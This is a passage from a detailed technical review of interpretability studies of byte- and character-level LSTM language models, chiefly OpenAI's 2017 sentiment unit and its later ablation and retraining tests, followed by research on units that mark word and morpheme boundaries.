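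| Yelp, full business reviews | 95.22 | 95.64 |
| Microsoft paraphrase corpus | 75.0 | 77.4 |
| Semantic relatedness of sentences (SICK) | 0.792 | 0.868 |

The result on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of labelled sentences from film reviews, drew the most attention. Radford and colleagues used a linear classifier to beat the previous best score of 90.2%, which came from an ensemble of 30 models. They used only the 6,920 whole-sentence labels, ignoring the treebank's grammatical structure and phrase labels.

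OpenAI reports that the byte model needed an average of 11 labelled examples over 100 runs to match a convolutional network trained on all 6,920, and 232 to match the ensemble. This comparison counts only labels, and the byte model had already processed 82 million reviews before it saw the first one. Labels cost more than unlabelled reviews, so the method saves money for anyone with a large body of text from the right domain.

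The three wins in the table are not fully independent, because the treebank and MR sentences come from the same base dataset. The CR sentences come from Amazon reviews, which Radford and colleagues say almost certainly overlap with their training corpus, so the model had probably processed some of the test sentences already, though without their labels. The model won only on short-review tasks. It also fell just short of the best result on the treebank's fine-grained version, which Radford and colleagues call confusing given its lead on the two-way version.

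### One unit against all 4,096

Radford and colleagues tested the sentiment unit directly on IMDB, a collection of full-length film reviews. They ran the model over each review and recorded the unit's final value. A histogram of these values had two clearly separated humps, one for negative reviews and one for positive ones. A threshold between the humps classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 91.87% for a strong supervised method based on word sequences. A classifier using all 4,096 units reached only 92.88%.

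This is much firmer evidence than the coloured text of 2015, because the fit of the unit's name was tested against an outside set of labels. Chance is an implausible explanation, even with 4,096 candidates, because no irrelevant unit would reach 92% on a large test set by luck. The paper's revised version adds that the best unit of a second model, which differed only in how its weights were parameterised, reached 92.42%.

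The gap of 0.58 points measures how much the other 4,095 units add once the classifier has the sentiment unit. They would add little if they held copies of the same signal, so the gap does not support Radford and colleagues' conclusion that almost all the sentiment information the model retains is in this one unit. Finding out what the other units hold requires removing the sentiment unit and retraining the classifier. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) later did this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, with almost no loss of accuracy.

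### How the unit moves through a text

Because the model updates its state after every byte, the unit has a value at each character of a review. Radford and colleagues coloured six reviews by this value, with red for negative and green for positive. They drew the six at random from 100 high-contrast reviews, so the display favours reviews with clear swings. One reviewer begins as a lifelong fan of Sean Connery and ends by calling the trip to the cinema a waste of time. The researchers describe the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment, meaning the sentiment of the passage the model is reading.

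OpenAI reports that the unit's value shifts sharply at strong words such as "best" and "horrendous", and also when a phrase or sentence ends. In a sentence saying that 99.8 percent of something "got lost in the film", the value drops after "lost" and further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion.

The second drop probably occurs because "lost" is ambiguous until the phrase ends, since a viewer can also get happily lost in a film. If so, the unit's value depends on how words combine, not just on which good and bad words appear. But this example can't rule out that the full stop itself triggers the update, whatever the sentence is about. Testing many sentences with the same words in different arrangements would separate the two explanations.

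The late updates may also explain why the procedure adds a space at the end of each text. Without the space, the unit might be read at the last letter, before its value had finished changing.

### Writing with the unit held fixed

A language model can also generate text by repeatedly drawing the next byte from its predicted probabilities and feeding it back in. Radford and colleagues generated reviews this way while holding the sentiment unit at +1 or −1 throughout. Other groups had built text generators with a separate control for sentiment, but this model acquired one without being trained for that purpose.

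The effect is plain in the paper's ten samples, five for each setting. With the unit at +1, the model praised a pair of trousers, a replacement cord and a hammock. With the unit at −1, one review called a package a waste of time and money, and another ended "Very disappointed." The sentences are often grammatical, which was impressive for a byte-level model in 2017, but they don't always fit together. One positive review starts with a weapon and ends with a recommendation to chess lovers.

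The negative samples are less consistent than the positive ones. One begins "Great little item" before complaining about fitting the product to a crib, and another praises a cover before calling part of it garbage. Radford and colleagues report that every negative sample contained negative sentences, but that some also contained positive ones. They suggest that this reflects the training corpus, which has over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The negative samples are still better evidence of the intervention's effect, because a model trained on mostly positive reviews would often write praise without it.

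The experiment is limited evidence about the model's normal behaviour, partly because the classifier and the generation test use different values. The classifier reads the memory cell c, but according to the revised paper the researchers fixed the hidden state h. In the equations of Krause and colleagues, h is tanh(c) multiplied by the output gate, which lies between 0 and 1. So h can approach +1 or −1 only if the cell value is extreme and the gate is fully open.

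Second, the values used in the generation test are probably far from normal. Wolfram's plot of the unit's hidden state over a review has a colour scale of only −0.1 to 0.1, which suggests that typical values are around a tenth of those in the test. The experiment shows that a large change to the unit's value changes the sentiment of the output, but it gives little evidence of how much effect the unit has at its ordinary values. Radford and colleagues did not try smaller values, count how often independent judges agreed with the intended sentiment, or remove the unit to see how much worse the model predicted real reviews.

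### Why sentiment, and why in one unit

Radford and colleagues call it an open question why the model represents sentiment so cleanly. They offer two partial answers, the first being that sentiment helps predict a review because it is such an important part of one. This could explain why the model represents sentiment somewhere, but not why it does so in a single unit.

Their second suggestion concerns the LSTM itself, whose gates act on each cell separately. If one cell held the sum of sentiment and formality and another held the difference, the network would have to change both cells by the same amount to revise its estimate of sentiment without changing formality. If sentiment has its own cell, one gate can preserve the estimate for hundreds of bytes and another can revise it when a strong word arrives. This argument is plausible, but it applies to LSTMs whatever their tokens are. If it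 is right, a word-level LSTM trained on the same reviews should develop a similar unit. Radford and colleagues trained no such model, so their experiment cannot show that bytes were necessary.

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever describe the sentiment unit as a scaled-up example of the line-position and quotation cells that Karpathy and colleagues had found earlier. OpenAI also said that such units were probably a general property of certain large networks trained to predict the next item in their input. At the time, the evidence came from one model trained on one corpus.

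### Where the representation fell short

The clearest sign of a limit came from Yelp's business reviews, a dataset of 598,000 examples that is far larger than the others. The classifier's accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples and rose by only a little over one percentage point as the number of labels grew ten-thousandfold. Its final accuracy of 95.22% was higher than that of a classifier based on word counts (93.66%) but lower than that of a linear classifier using the 500,000 most frequent word sequences of up to five words (95.64%).

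Radford and colleagues give three reasons for this "capacity ceiling". The training corpus covers products, so the model may not represent what matters in a restaurant or hotel, such as hospitality, location and atmosphere. A linear classifier on fixed features can learn only a limited amount. And because the model works on bytes, they believe it concentrates on the last few sentences of a document instead of the whole.

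The second reason needs refining, since the winning method was also linear. It had 500,000 features instead of 4,096, so it had much more to gain from additional labels. One would also expect an early plateau if the classifier relies mostly on the sentiment unit. Ten examples are enough to learn which end of the unit is positive and roughly where to put the threshold, so the remaining half a million labels would add little.

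The third reason directly involves tokenisation. A byte-level LSTM has to hold a cell's value for 1,000 steps to carry it through a 1,000-byte review, while a word-level LSTM has to hold it for roughly 180. The byte model's training signal also covered only about 45 words at a time. OpenAI suspected that the model struggled to remember information over hundreds or thousands of steps, and its results on long documents were weaker relative to other methods.

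But the read-out could produce the same weakness even if the model forgot nothing. If the unit tracks local sentiment, its last value reflects the end of the review, whatever information the rest of the state retains. A review that praises a meal for five paragraphs and ends with a complaint about the parking would then score as negative. Averaging the unit's value over the whole text would have been a simple check, but Radford and colleagues report only the final state.

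Outside sentiment, the model came close to other methods at judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, but did poorly on SICK, which tests how closely two sentences are related in meaning. The SICK sentences describe images and videos, such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish", and Radford and colleagues attributed the low score to how little these resemble product reviews. That probably explains part of it. Yet skip-thought, which was trained on books rather than captions, scored 0.858 against the byte model's 0.792. Novels may be closer to captions than reviews are, since novels and captions both describe people and animals doing things. The byte model may also have kept too little information about who did what to whom, because it learned only what helps to predict reviews.

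Radford and colleagues proposed addressing the narrow domain by training on a wider mix of texts. For long documents, they suggested models that work on several timescales, with some parts of the network updating less often than once per byte.

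## Tests of the sentiment unit, 2017–2019

Radford and colleagues found the sentiment unit in one trained network and a close variant of it, and they read its value only after the last byte of each text. Over the next two years, other researchers removed the unit, changed how they read its value, and retrained the model from scratch. Donnelly and Roegiest, of Kira Systems in Toronto, ran the most thorough test.

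### Removing the unit

Donnelly and Roegiest used the weights OpenAI had released. As in the original study, they trained a logistic regression on the list of final cell values. They then repeated the training without the sentiment unit, and again with only the sentiment unit. The table gives the percentage of test texts each classifier labelled correctly.

| Units given to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | MR | CR | IMDB |
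|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

On the treebank, the classifier scored slightly higher without the sentiment unit (91.87%) than with it (91.76%). Donnelly and Roegiest take this as a sign that the unit can hinder a classifier, but the evidence is weak. Their scores are consistent with the treebank's standard test set of 1,821 sentences, on which the difference is two sentences. On the other three datasets, deleting the unit lowered the score by 0.5 to 0.7 points. So the unit contributes a little, but the other 4,095 units hold nearly all the information that the classifier needs.

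The unit alone came within 0.8 percentage points of the full list's accuracy on IMDB's long reviews. On each of the three sets of short texts, it was about 3 points less accurate, making 24% to 39% more errors. Radford and colleagues had based their claim on IMDB, the dataset where the unit does best, when they said that almost all the model's sentiment information is in one number.

Donnelly and Roegiest also deleted each of the 4,096 units in turn, retraining the classifier every time. The best of these classifiers reached 92.15% on the treebank, getting seven more sentences right than the classifier that used all the units. The unit deleted in that case was barely better than chance on its own. With 4,096 attempts, luck could easily produce a gain of seven sentences. Deleting several of the apparently harmful units together did not substantially improve accuracy, as one would expect if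 the individual gains were mostly luck.

### A hundred weak units against one strong one

In a further test, 1,000 classifiers were each trained on 100 units picked at random. Their scores formed a roughly bell-shaped curve with the sentiment unit's score in the lower tail, so 100 random units usually did better than the sentiment unit. Its inclusion in some of the samples cannot explain this, because a random 100 of the 4,096 units includes it only about once in 41 draws.

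They also deleted units cumulatively, starting with those with the highest weights in the classifier. Accuracy fell to the sentiment unit's level only when about 100 units were left, and then collapsed. This result is harder to interpret because they do not specify whether they ranked the weights by absolute value. If they didn't, the last 100 units are those with the most negative weights, which may be among the most informative.

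How can a unit predict sentiment so well and still be dispensable? Part of the answer is that weak evidence adds up. Suppose that each unit's value is a sentiment signal plus bell-curve noise, and that a weak unit alone classifies 55% of texts correctly. If the noise is independent from unit to unit, it partly cancels when a classifier adds up n units, and the signal grows relative to the noise by a factor of √n:

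accuracy = Φ(d√n)

In the formula for accuracy, Φ(d√n), Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, d is the strength of one unit's signal relative to its noise, and n is the number of units. An accuracy of 55% for one unit corresponds to d = 0.126. For 100 such units, d√n is 1.26 and the accuracy is 89.6%, slightly above the sentiment unit's 88.52% on the treebank.

This explanation must be incomplete. The squares of independent signal strengths add, so in the same idealised case, combining the hundred weak units with the sentiment unit (d = 1.20) would raise accuracy to 95.9%. Deleting the sentiment unit would then lower accuracy by more than six points, but in practice it made almost no difference.

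The units' errors must therefore overlap. Suppose the model represents a sarcastic review as positive, and every unit with some sentiment signal reflects that mistake. Adding up many weak units cancels the noise specific to each and recovers the model's overall estimate of the review's sentiment, including the mistake. The sentiment unit holds the same estimate with less noise, so it adds no information once the classifier has enough weak units.

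The comparison also depends on the number of labels. A classifier on 100 units has to learn 100 weights, while one on the sentiment unit needs only a direction and a threshold. Donnelly and Roegiest trained the 100-unit classifier on about 70% of each dataset, or several thousand sentences for the treebank. They did not repeat the test with only a few labels, where the single unit would probably outperform the 100 units.

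The test also does not show that the language model doesn't need the unit. Donnelly and Roegiest removed it from the classifier's input after the model had finished reading, so it was active at every step. In an LSTM, each unit's output influences all the other units at the next step, so the other units may have copied their sentiment signal from the sentiment unit. A researcher could check this by holding the unit at its average value while the model reads, then measuring the model's loss on reviews and training a classifier on the remaining units. Donnelly and Roegiest did not do this.

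### The last state and the mean of all states

Radford and colleagues had suspected that their model concentrated on the last few sentences of a long document. Donnelly and Roegiest tested whether this was partly because the classifier used each cell's final value. They replaced the final values with each cell's mean over all the bytes of the text, and also tried giving the classifier both sets of values. They then added sentiment words to the end of the test texts, one for the treebank and ten for IMDB, without changing the labels. The table shows the percentages of correct answers on both datasets.

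| Test texts | Final state | Mean state | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treebank, unchanged | 91.76 | 88.03 | 91.76 |
| Treebank + "Wonderful" | 52.17 | 89.13 | 53.93 |
| Treebank + "Terrible" | 72.16 | 89.02 | 73.31 |
| IMDB, unchanged | 92.28 | 92.82 | 93.86 |
| IMDB + ten positive words | 50.30 | 89.73 | 61.25 |
| IMDB + ten negative words | 53.17 | 92.68 | 81.29 |

A score near 50% here means that the added word determines the label. Half of the treebank's sentences are positive and half are negative, so a classifier that called every sentence positive because of "Wonderful" would score 50%. The measured score was 52.17%. If the classifier still labelled every positive sentence correctly, it was right about only 4% of the negative ones.

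The 50% score is probably because "Wonderful" pushes the weighted sum towards positive for nearly every text, and on a short text pushes it far enough to cross the threshold. Random guessing would also score 50%, but the classifier's weights are fixed, so its labels are not random. "Terrible" had a weaker effect. By the same arithmetic, about 44% of the positive sentences kept their correct label.

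The mean is much harder to shift. "Wonderful" and the space before it take up ten bytes, so adding them to a 100-byte sentence supplies only 10 of the 110 states in the average. Accuracy rose by about a point, or 20 sentences, which is strange because the added word contradicts half of the labels. Differences of a point or so in these tables are therefore unreliable.

On unchanged short texts, the mean did worse than the final state. Donnelly and Roegiest suggest that short reviews end before the mean can settle. In "The film was unwatchable.", for example, 13 of the 25 bytes come before the first letter of the opinion, so over half of the averaged states cannot reflect it. In a long review, the mean can reflect many opinions. Using both read-outs on IMDB gained 1.6 points over the final state alone. The same network produced both scores, so part of its weakness on long documents came from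 the read-out, not from forgetting.

The final state also depends on earlier words. Adding a single "Wonderful" to the IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long as the other texts, left accuracy at 91.16%, and it took ten added words to reduce it to about 50%. The LSTM's update rule may explain this. One byte can add or subtract at most 1 from a cell, because the candidate content lies between −1 and 1 and the input gate between 0 and 1. If the forget gate stays near 1, a cell can build up a much larger value over a long, consistently negative review, and one positive word may not reverse it.

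Donnelly and Roegiest applied these tests to the full list of 4,096 values, so the results do not show how much of the damage came through the sentiment unit. The unit probably played a large part, since it follows the sentiment of the passage the model is reading. They also found that the classifier gave large weights to more units with the mean read-out, so how concentrated sentiment appears depends partly on which states a researcher reads.

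### What remains of the single-number claim

On long reviews, the sentiment unit alone predicts sentiment nearly as well as the full state, as Radford and colleagues claimed. But they were wrong to infer that the other units hold little information about sentiment. The same signal is spread across many of them, where it is harder to see. Training on unlabelled reviews did produce a unit that carries this signal unusually cleanly, so a person can find it and a classifier can use it with very few labels.

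Donnelly and Roegiest cite *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, by Morcos and colleagues (2018), for evidence that networks with interpretable units do not necessarily perform better, and that reliance on such units may be a sign of overfitting. The warning about overfitting fits the sentiment unit poorly, because the deletion test showed that a classifier need not rely on it, and the unit developed on Amazon product reviews but also works on film reviews. The point about performance fits better, because a classifier that uses only the unit is easy to understand but about three points less accurate on short texts.

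### Retraining the model

To test whether the sentiment unit was an accident of one training run, Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own copy of the model. They again found one unit with a far larger classifier weight than the others, but its high values indicated negative sentiment, the reverse of the original. They report the same reversal in NVIDIA's reproduction.

The reversal is expected, because the sign of an LSTM cell is arbitrary. Since tanh(−c) = −tanh(c), reversing the sign of all the weights that produce a cell's candidate content reverses the cell's value and output at every step. Reversing the sign of the weights that act on that output then restores every prediction exactly. The two networks compute the same function, and the random starting weights determine which one training produces. A unit's position in the list is also arbitrary.

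Puri, Kirby and colleagues at NVIDIA mainly wanted to speed up training. In *Large Scale Language Modeling* (2018), they retrained the character-level mLSTM on the same reviews, using 128 graphics processors to cut the training time from a month to about four hours. They tested each trained network on sentiment in the same way as the original, so their scores also show how the quality of the representation varies with prediction loss. The table gives a selection of the results, including the original model's. All the networks have 4,096 units except the last.

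| Network | Bits per character | Treebank | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2017 | 1.12 | 91.9 | 92.8 |
| Retrained, lowest loss at this size | 1.090 | 90.6 | 92.7 |
| Retrained on 128 processors | 1.132 | 90.1 | 90.4 |
| Retrained briefly, learning rate too low | 1.380 | 75.2 | 74.8 |
| Retrained with 8,192 units | 1.038 | 93.8 | not given |

Large differences in loss came with large differences in sentiment accuracy, which supports the idea that the model learns sentiment as part of learning to predict reviews. Small differences in loss did not reliably predict accuracy. The retrained network with the lowest loss at the original size was less accurate on the treebank than the original. Puri and colleagues give no scores for single units, so their results do not show whether sentiment became more or less concentrated as the network grew.

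Two student projects at the University of Freiburg looked for the unit, using ordinary LSTMs in place of the mLSTM. João Carvalho trained a byte-level LSTM with 2,048 units for 22 days on about 65 million reviews. Unit 981 stood out in the classifier's weights, again with the sign reversed. It scored 80% on the treebank by itself, against 84.8% for all units together. It mislabelled "Sometimes, nothing satisfies like old-fashioned swashbuckling" as negative, perhaps because of the word "nothing".

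Carvalho's classifier was seven points less accurate than the original, perhaps partly because it used an ordinary LSTM. But the network was also half as wide and predicted the reviews less well, with a loss of about 1.21 bits per byte. At a similar loss of 1.218, one of Puri and colleagues' poorly trained mLSTMs scored 87.1% on the treebank. Most of the shortfall therefore seems to be associated with weaker prediction, whatever the type of cell.

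In the bachelor's thesis *Finding Semantic Units in Deep Language Models*, Denk (2018) trained character-level LSTMs with 1,024 to 4,096 units on subsets of 0.2 million, 2 million and 20 million reviews. No sentiment unit appeared with 0.2 million reviews, but one did appear in a 2,048-unit network trained on 20 million. Larger networks did better, while the number of characters over which the training signal could travel made little difference. The best classifier using all units reached about 87% on the treebank.

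The failure at 0.2 million reviews may have come from too little variety in the data or from too few weight updates. Each network went through its data once, so the smallest dataset gave about a hundredth as many updates as the largest, assuming equal batch sizes. Training on the smallest dataset for 100 passes would show whether the number of updates was the problem, although the network might then memorise the reviews.

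Some units seem to need much less data than the sentiment unit. Denk also trained networks on 23,220 emails, and in a preliminary version a single unit separated spam from ordinary email with 87% accuracy, compared with 91% for all units together. The spam unit's results in the main experiments were uneven. Spam may be easier to detect than sentiment because it often has visible signs, such as odd formatting. On song lyrics, no unit for happy or sad mood appeared, and even all units together did poorly.

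### Did reading bytes cause the unit?

The 2017 model combined several choices that could each have helped to produce the sentiment unit. Later work varied some of them.

| Choice in 2017 | Later variation | Sentiment unit found? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative LSTM | Ordinary LSTM | Yes |
| 4,096 units | 2,048 units | Yes |
| 82 million reviews | 65 million or 20 million | Yes |
| 82 million reviews | 0.2 million | No |
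| Product reviews | No comparable search on other text | Unknown |
| Bytes | Characters, which are nearly the same in English | Yes |
| Bytes | Subwords or words | Unknown |

The Freiburg projects changed several things at once and a sentiment unit still appeared, so none of the multiplicative cell, the full width and the full dataset was necessary. An LSTM of some kind may still have been necessary. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) reports that two units largely handle the information about singular and plural that LSTMs need for long-distance agreement. This supports Radford and colleagues' suggestion that an LSTM's gates make it more likely to give a feature its own unit, but the paper covers grammar rather than sentiment and does not compare different kinds of token.

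The effect of the text domain is also unclear. Lakomkin, Bothe and Wermter (2017), in *GradAscent at EmoInt-2017*, used the 2017 model to predict how strongly tweets express anger, fear, joy or sadness. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.470 with human ratings. An LSTM trained on tweets, which are much closer to the test data, reached only 0.312. However, it had 1,024 units and was trained on just 1.6 million tweets, so its size and training data may account for the gap. Adding the mean of all states to the final state raised the correlations slightly, to 0.474 and 0.319.

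Lakomkin and colleagues also built a word-level model, which scored 0.326. It had 32 units and learned from about 3,600 labelled tweets without first training as a language model, so its low score is not evidence that reading characters gives better representations than reading words.

Kant, Puri and colleagues (2018) came closest to comparing tokens on the original Amazon reviews, in *Practical Text Classification With Large Pre-Trained Language Models*. They trained a transformer with a vocabulary of 32,000 subwords and an mLSTM based on Puri and colleagues' character-level network on the reviews, then fine-tuned both by training the whole of each network further on labelled texts. The transformer scored 90.9% on the treebank and the mLSTM 90.4%, a difference of about nine sentences. The transformer's lead was much larger at classifying emotions in tweets. On one set of tweets, its average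 F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.606, against 0.438 for the mLSTM.

This does not isolate the effect of tokens, because the architecture changed along with them. Fine-tuning also alters the internal states, and Kant and colleagues did not examine single units. They did compare vocabularies within the transformer, and 32,000 subwords gave a lower loss in bits per character than a small vocabulary after one pass through the reviews. That result concerns prediction and does not show how the model represents sentiment.

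None of these groups reports training a subword or word-level LSTM on the Amazon reviews and searching it for a sentiment unit, so the claim that bytes caused the unit lacks its most basic control. The experiment would have been easy to set up. NVIDIA's *sentiment discovery*, the public code behind both of these papers, has an option for training the mLSTM on subwords and a separate script that picks out the most relevant units (one by default) and fits a classifier to them alone.

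Subword transformers also represent sentiment, usually as a direction across many units, so a model does not need to read bytes to learn the feature. Whether reading bytes helps to concentrate sentiment in one unit remains open. To keep half of its value over an average review of some 460 bytes, or 80 words, without new input, a cell needs a forget gate of about 0.9985 if the model reads bytes, but only 0.991 if it reads words. A cell that has to hold its value so steadily may be hard to share with other features, so bytes might encourage a dedicated unit. However, a word-level model has a separate vector for "horrendous" and does not have to learn its spelling first, so it might develop a sentiment unit from far fewer reviews, perhaps even from the 0.2 million that were too few for Denk's character models.

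An experiment comparing byte-level and word-level LSTMs could not match both their width and their number of parameters. A word-level LSTM with 4,096 units and a vocabulary of 30,000 words needs about 123 million weights just to turn its state into predictions, more than the byte model's 86 million parameters in total. Matching the number of parameters would therefore require a narrower hidden state. A training window of 256 tokens would also cover about 45 words in the byte model and 256 in the word model. A researcher could train one word model matched on width and another matched on parameters, each from several random starts, and compare the accuracy of the best single unit with that of all units together.

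## How character models represent words and morphemes, 2018–2019

A character model receives individual characters rather than words, so it has to work out which letters belong together before it can follow a passage. In 2018 and 2019, several groups examined how character-level LSTMs do this and found single units whose values peak at the ends of words and morphemes. One group also compared its character models with word models on tests of grammar and meaning.

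### A unit that peaks at the ends of words

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, trained a small LSTM with one layer of 256 units on the first seven million characters of an English Wikipedia corpus. The text kept its spaces, which the network processed like any other character. About one in 20 words the model generated did not exist, but some of these followed English patterns. "Breaked" adds the regular past-tense ending to a verb, and "indicatement" turns a verb into a noun.

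To look for the source of this ability, they ran the training text through the finished model and listed the five positions at which each unit had its largest absolute value. About 40 units, or 16%, showed a recognisable pattern, though this figure, like Karpathy's 5%, is not based on a fixed criterion. One unit peaked at closing punctuation marks, often after dates. Another peaked where "-ion" or a related ending such as "-ation" was likely to follow, as in "introdu" and "accommoda".

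A unit labelled the "word unit" peaked at the ends of words. In the string "its daily paper) grew accordingly", this unit also peaked inside two words, after "it" in "its" and after "according" in "accordingly".

Such a unit might signal that a familiar string has just ended, or it might help to predict the next space. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez favour the familiar-string explanation. The unit did not peak at the closing bracket in the example, although a space usually follows one. Over the whole training text, its correlation with the probability that the model gave to a following space was only 0.08. The unit is therefore not a copy of the space prediction, but it could still contribute to it, since the output layer adds up all 256 units and the others may mask its effect. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez could have tested this by changing the unit's value and measuring the effect on the probability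 of a space, but they did not.

### Morphemes found through words

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez also tested whether the model's states encode morpheme boundaries, such as the one between "drink" and "ing". They used an LSTM probe that took the frozen model's state after each character and labelled that position as a boundary or not. Their data consisted of 2,275 words with reference divisions, each placed in up to 15 contexts from Wikipedia, and they kept 10% of it for testing.

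The paper reports the probe's precision (the share of predicted boundaries that are real), recall (the share of real boundaries that the probe finds) and F1 score, which combines the two. The overall F1 score for boundaries inside words was 53.3, but it varied greatly with the kind of boundary.

| Position | Example | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morpheme boundary where a word could end | agree+ment | 76.6 | 62.6 | 68.9 |
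| Morpheme boundary where no word could end | intens+ify | 23.1 | 34.2 | 27.6 |
| Actual end of a word | agreement | 98.5 | 84.4 | 90.9 |

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018) conclude that their character model learns morpheme boundaries mainly by extension from word boundaries. In ordinary text, a space often follows "agree", so the model learns that a word can end there and applies this to the boundary inside "agreement". No space follows "intens", so the model lacks this cue for the boundary inside "intensify".

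The probe's errors fit this account. It divided "antenna" after "ant", although "ant" was not among the morphemes in its own training data, so the information probably came from the language model. Its errors also depended on context. It put a boundary after the "in" of "included" when the preceding words were "the English term propaganda", where the preposition "in" could come next. It put none after the "in" of "intensely" when the preceding words were "the Himalayan regions of", where the preposition would be ungrammatical.

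However, part of the gap between 68.9 and 27.6 may come from the task itself. The probe receives only the letters up to the current position, so "dislike" and "distance" look the same after "dis". An earlier segmentation system that uses the letters on both sides scored 86.5 overall.

In another experiment, they tested whether the model had learned which suffixes go with which words, such as "-ment" with verbs and "-hood" with nouns. To prevent the model from relying on memorised combinations, they had it invent words such as "restruct" and "cosmony", which they sorted into verbs, nouns and adjectives with a part-of-speech probe. They then computed the average probability of 19 suffixes after each class.

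For 11 of the 19, the probability was highest after the correct class. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez call this almost 70%, but it is 58%. A model picking at random among the three classes would get 11 or more right about once in 40 attempts, so the result is probably not luck.

The model wrongly gave the suffix "-ion" the highest probability after nouns, although the suffix attaches to verbs. Words ending in "-ion" occurred 18,945 times in the training text, while their bases occurred without it only about 9,755 times. A string such as "populat" was therefore usually the start of a noun, and the model's predictions reflected this.

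Kementchedjhieva and Lopez warn that other character models may not have a word unit, since a different random start can change what a network learns. They also note that English suits their model unusually well, because its suffixes often follow a string that is already a word. Spaces would help the network much less in a language whose stems rarely stand alone.

### Boundary units without white space

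If the network learns boundaries from spaces, removing the spaces should make boundaries much harder to find. In *Tabula nearly rasa*, Hahn and Baroni (2019) deleted all white space from the English, German and Italian Wikipedias and trained character-level LSTMs and plain recurrent networks on the unbroken, lower-case text. Without spaces, a unit that tracks boundaries can't simply be responding to the space itself, as the white-space unit of 2016 may have been.

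The English LSTM trained without spaces had a loss of 1.62 bits per character, compared with 1.32 for one trained with spaces. These figures are not directly comparable, because spaces count as characters and are easy to predict. If there is one space for every five other characters, the loss per word is 6 × 1.32 = 7.9 bits with spaces and 5 × 1.62 = 8.1 bits without them. On that assumption, removing the spaces made the text only slightly harder to predict.

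To find boundary units, they followed three steps:

1. Pick 10,000 positions from the training text, half of them at the last letter of a word and half elsewhere.
2. Record every hidden unit's activation at each position.
3. Correlate each unit's activations with a variable that is 1 at word ends and 0 elsewhere.

Each network had very few units with a high correlation. Hahn and Baroni first set a minimum of 0.70 and missed these units, because the best LSTM units reached 0.58 in English, 0.69 in German and 0.57 in Italian. With 10,000 positions, the best of several thousand irrelevant units would reach only about 0.04 by chance.

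They then used the best unit to detect word ends with a classifier whose only parameter was a threshold on the unit's activation. They set the threshold on 1,000 characters of running text and tested it on a million. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the whole hidden layer. They also ran a stricter version of the test, with equal numbers of word-end and other positions and no word in both the training and the test data. The table gives the results for the LSTMs.

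| Test and classifier | English | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running text, one unit (F1) | 87.7 | 86.6 | 85.6 |
| Running text, whole layer (F1) | 93.0 | 91.9 | 92.2 |
| New words, one unit (accuracy, %) | 77.5 | 80.8 | 75.5 |
| New words, whole layer (accuracy, %) | 90.0 | 79.7 | 82.9 |

If one character in five ends a word, labelling every position as a word end would give an F1 score of only 33. One unit therefore carries most of the information the classifier gets from the whole layer. In German, the single unit even did better on new words, probably because the whole-layer classifier had to fit 1,024 weights to 1,000 examples.

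The plain recurrent networks also encoded word ends, but less of the information was concentrated in a single unit. In English, the whole layer scored 90.5 on running text and the best unit only 65.6. This is consistent with Radford and colleagues' suggestion that an LSTM's gates encourage it to represent a feature in a single unit.

Hahn and Baroni take 50% as the chance level on the stricter test, but that figure is too low for some languages. Goriely and Buttery (2025), in *BabyLM's First Words*, applied the same test to small transformers that read phonemes, the distinct sounds of speech, in 31 languages. Probes on untrained networks scored between 51% in French and 68% in Italian. Four vowels end 84% of the Italian words, so the last sound is a strong hint of a word boundary. Written Italian has a similar pattern, which makes the Italian unit's 75.5% less impressive. But the trained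 networks scored significantly higher than the untrained ones in all 31 languages, so they had learned something about boundaries beyond this hint.

There is another gap in the case that the units arose without any marks of word ends. Hahn and Baroni kept punctuation, reasoning that it plays a role similar to intonation in speech. Every comma or full stop marks the end of a word, and a unit that helps to predict punctuation would peak at the ends of words too. In Goriely and Buttery's data, the ends of utterances remained marked. For 38 of their 60 trained models, the best signal of a word boundary was the probability that the utterance would end there, ahead of signals based on how hard the next sound was to predict. (Designers of later byte-level transformers use related signals to group bytes into longer units.)

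### What the German unit does with "Hauptaufgabe"

Hahn and Baroni plot the German boundary unit's activation over a phrase containing *Hauptaufgabe* ("main task"). The word combines *Haupt* ("main") and *Aufgabe* ("task"), which itself combines *auf* ("on") and *Gabe* ("giving" or "gift"). The network receives "hauptaufgabe" with no space on either side.

1. The unit peaks after "haupt". Many German compounds start this way, including *Hauptstadt* ("capital city") and *Hauptbahnhof* ("main station"), so a boundary is a good guess even before the next letter arrives.
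2. It peaks after "auf", which is also a common preposition.
3. It peaks after "gabe", where the word really ends.

The peaks after "haupt" and "auf" would count as errors for the single-unit classifier if they crossed its threshold, although both mark real morpheme boundaries. Some other peaks are mistakes. In an English example, the unit peaks after "but" in the surname "Buttrich" because those letters spell a common word.

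The German classifier's most frequent errors show a similar pattern. Of the 30 word boundaries it missed most often, 24 lay between common words that often occur together, such as *bis zu* ("up to"), and three were in city names such as Los Angeles. The false boundaries it predicted mostly followed prefixes, suffixes and parts of compounds, or common short words inside longer ones, such as *sie* ("she") in *sieben* ("seven"). The unit therefore seems to respond to the end of any string that recurs as a whole, whether it is shorter or longer than a word.

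The unit might also be tracking uncertainty about the next letter, because many letters can follow "haupt". Hahn and Baroni did not compare its activity with the model's uncertainty, or remove the unit to check whether the network's predictions became worse.

### Hidden states after a space

A boundary unit marks where a word ends but does not identify the word. In *Interpreting Word-Level Hidden State Behaviour of Character-Level LSTM Language Models*, Hiebert, Peterson and colleagues (2018) looked for word-level information in the whole hidden state. They trained an LSTM with three layers of 512 units on *War and Peace*, leaving the spaces in. They then recorded the third layer's hidden state at every space and line break in the first 250,000 characters, where the network has just read one word and has to predict the first letter of the next.

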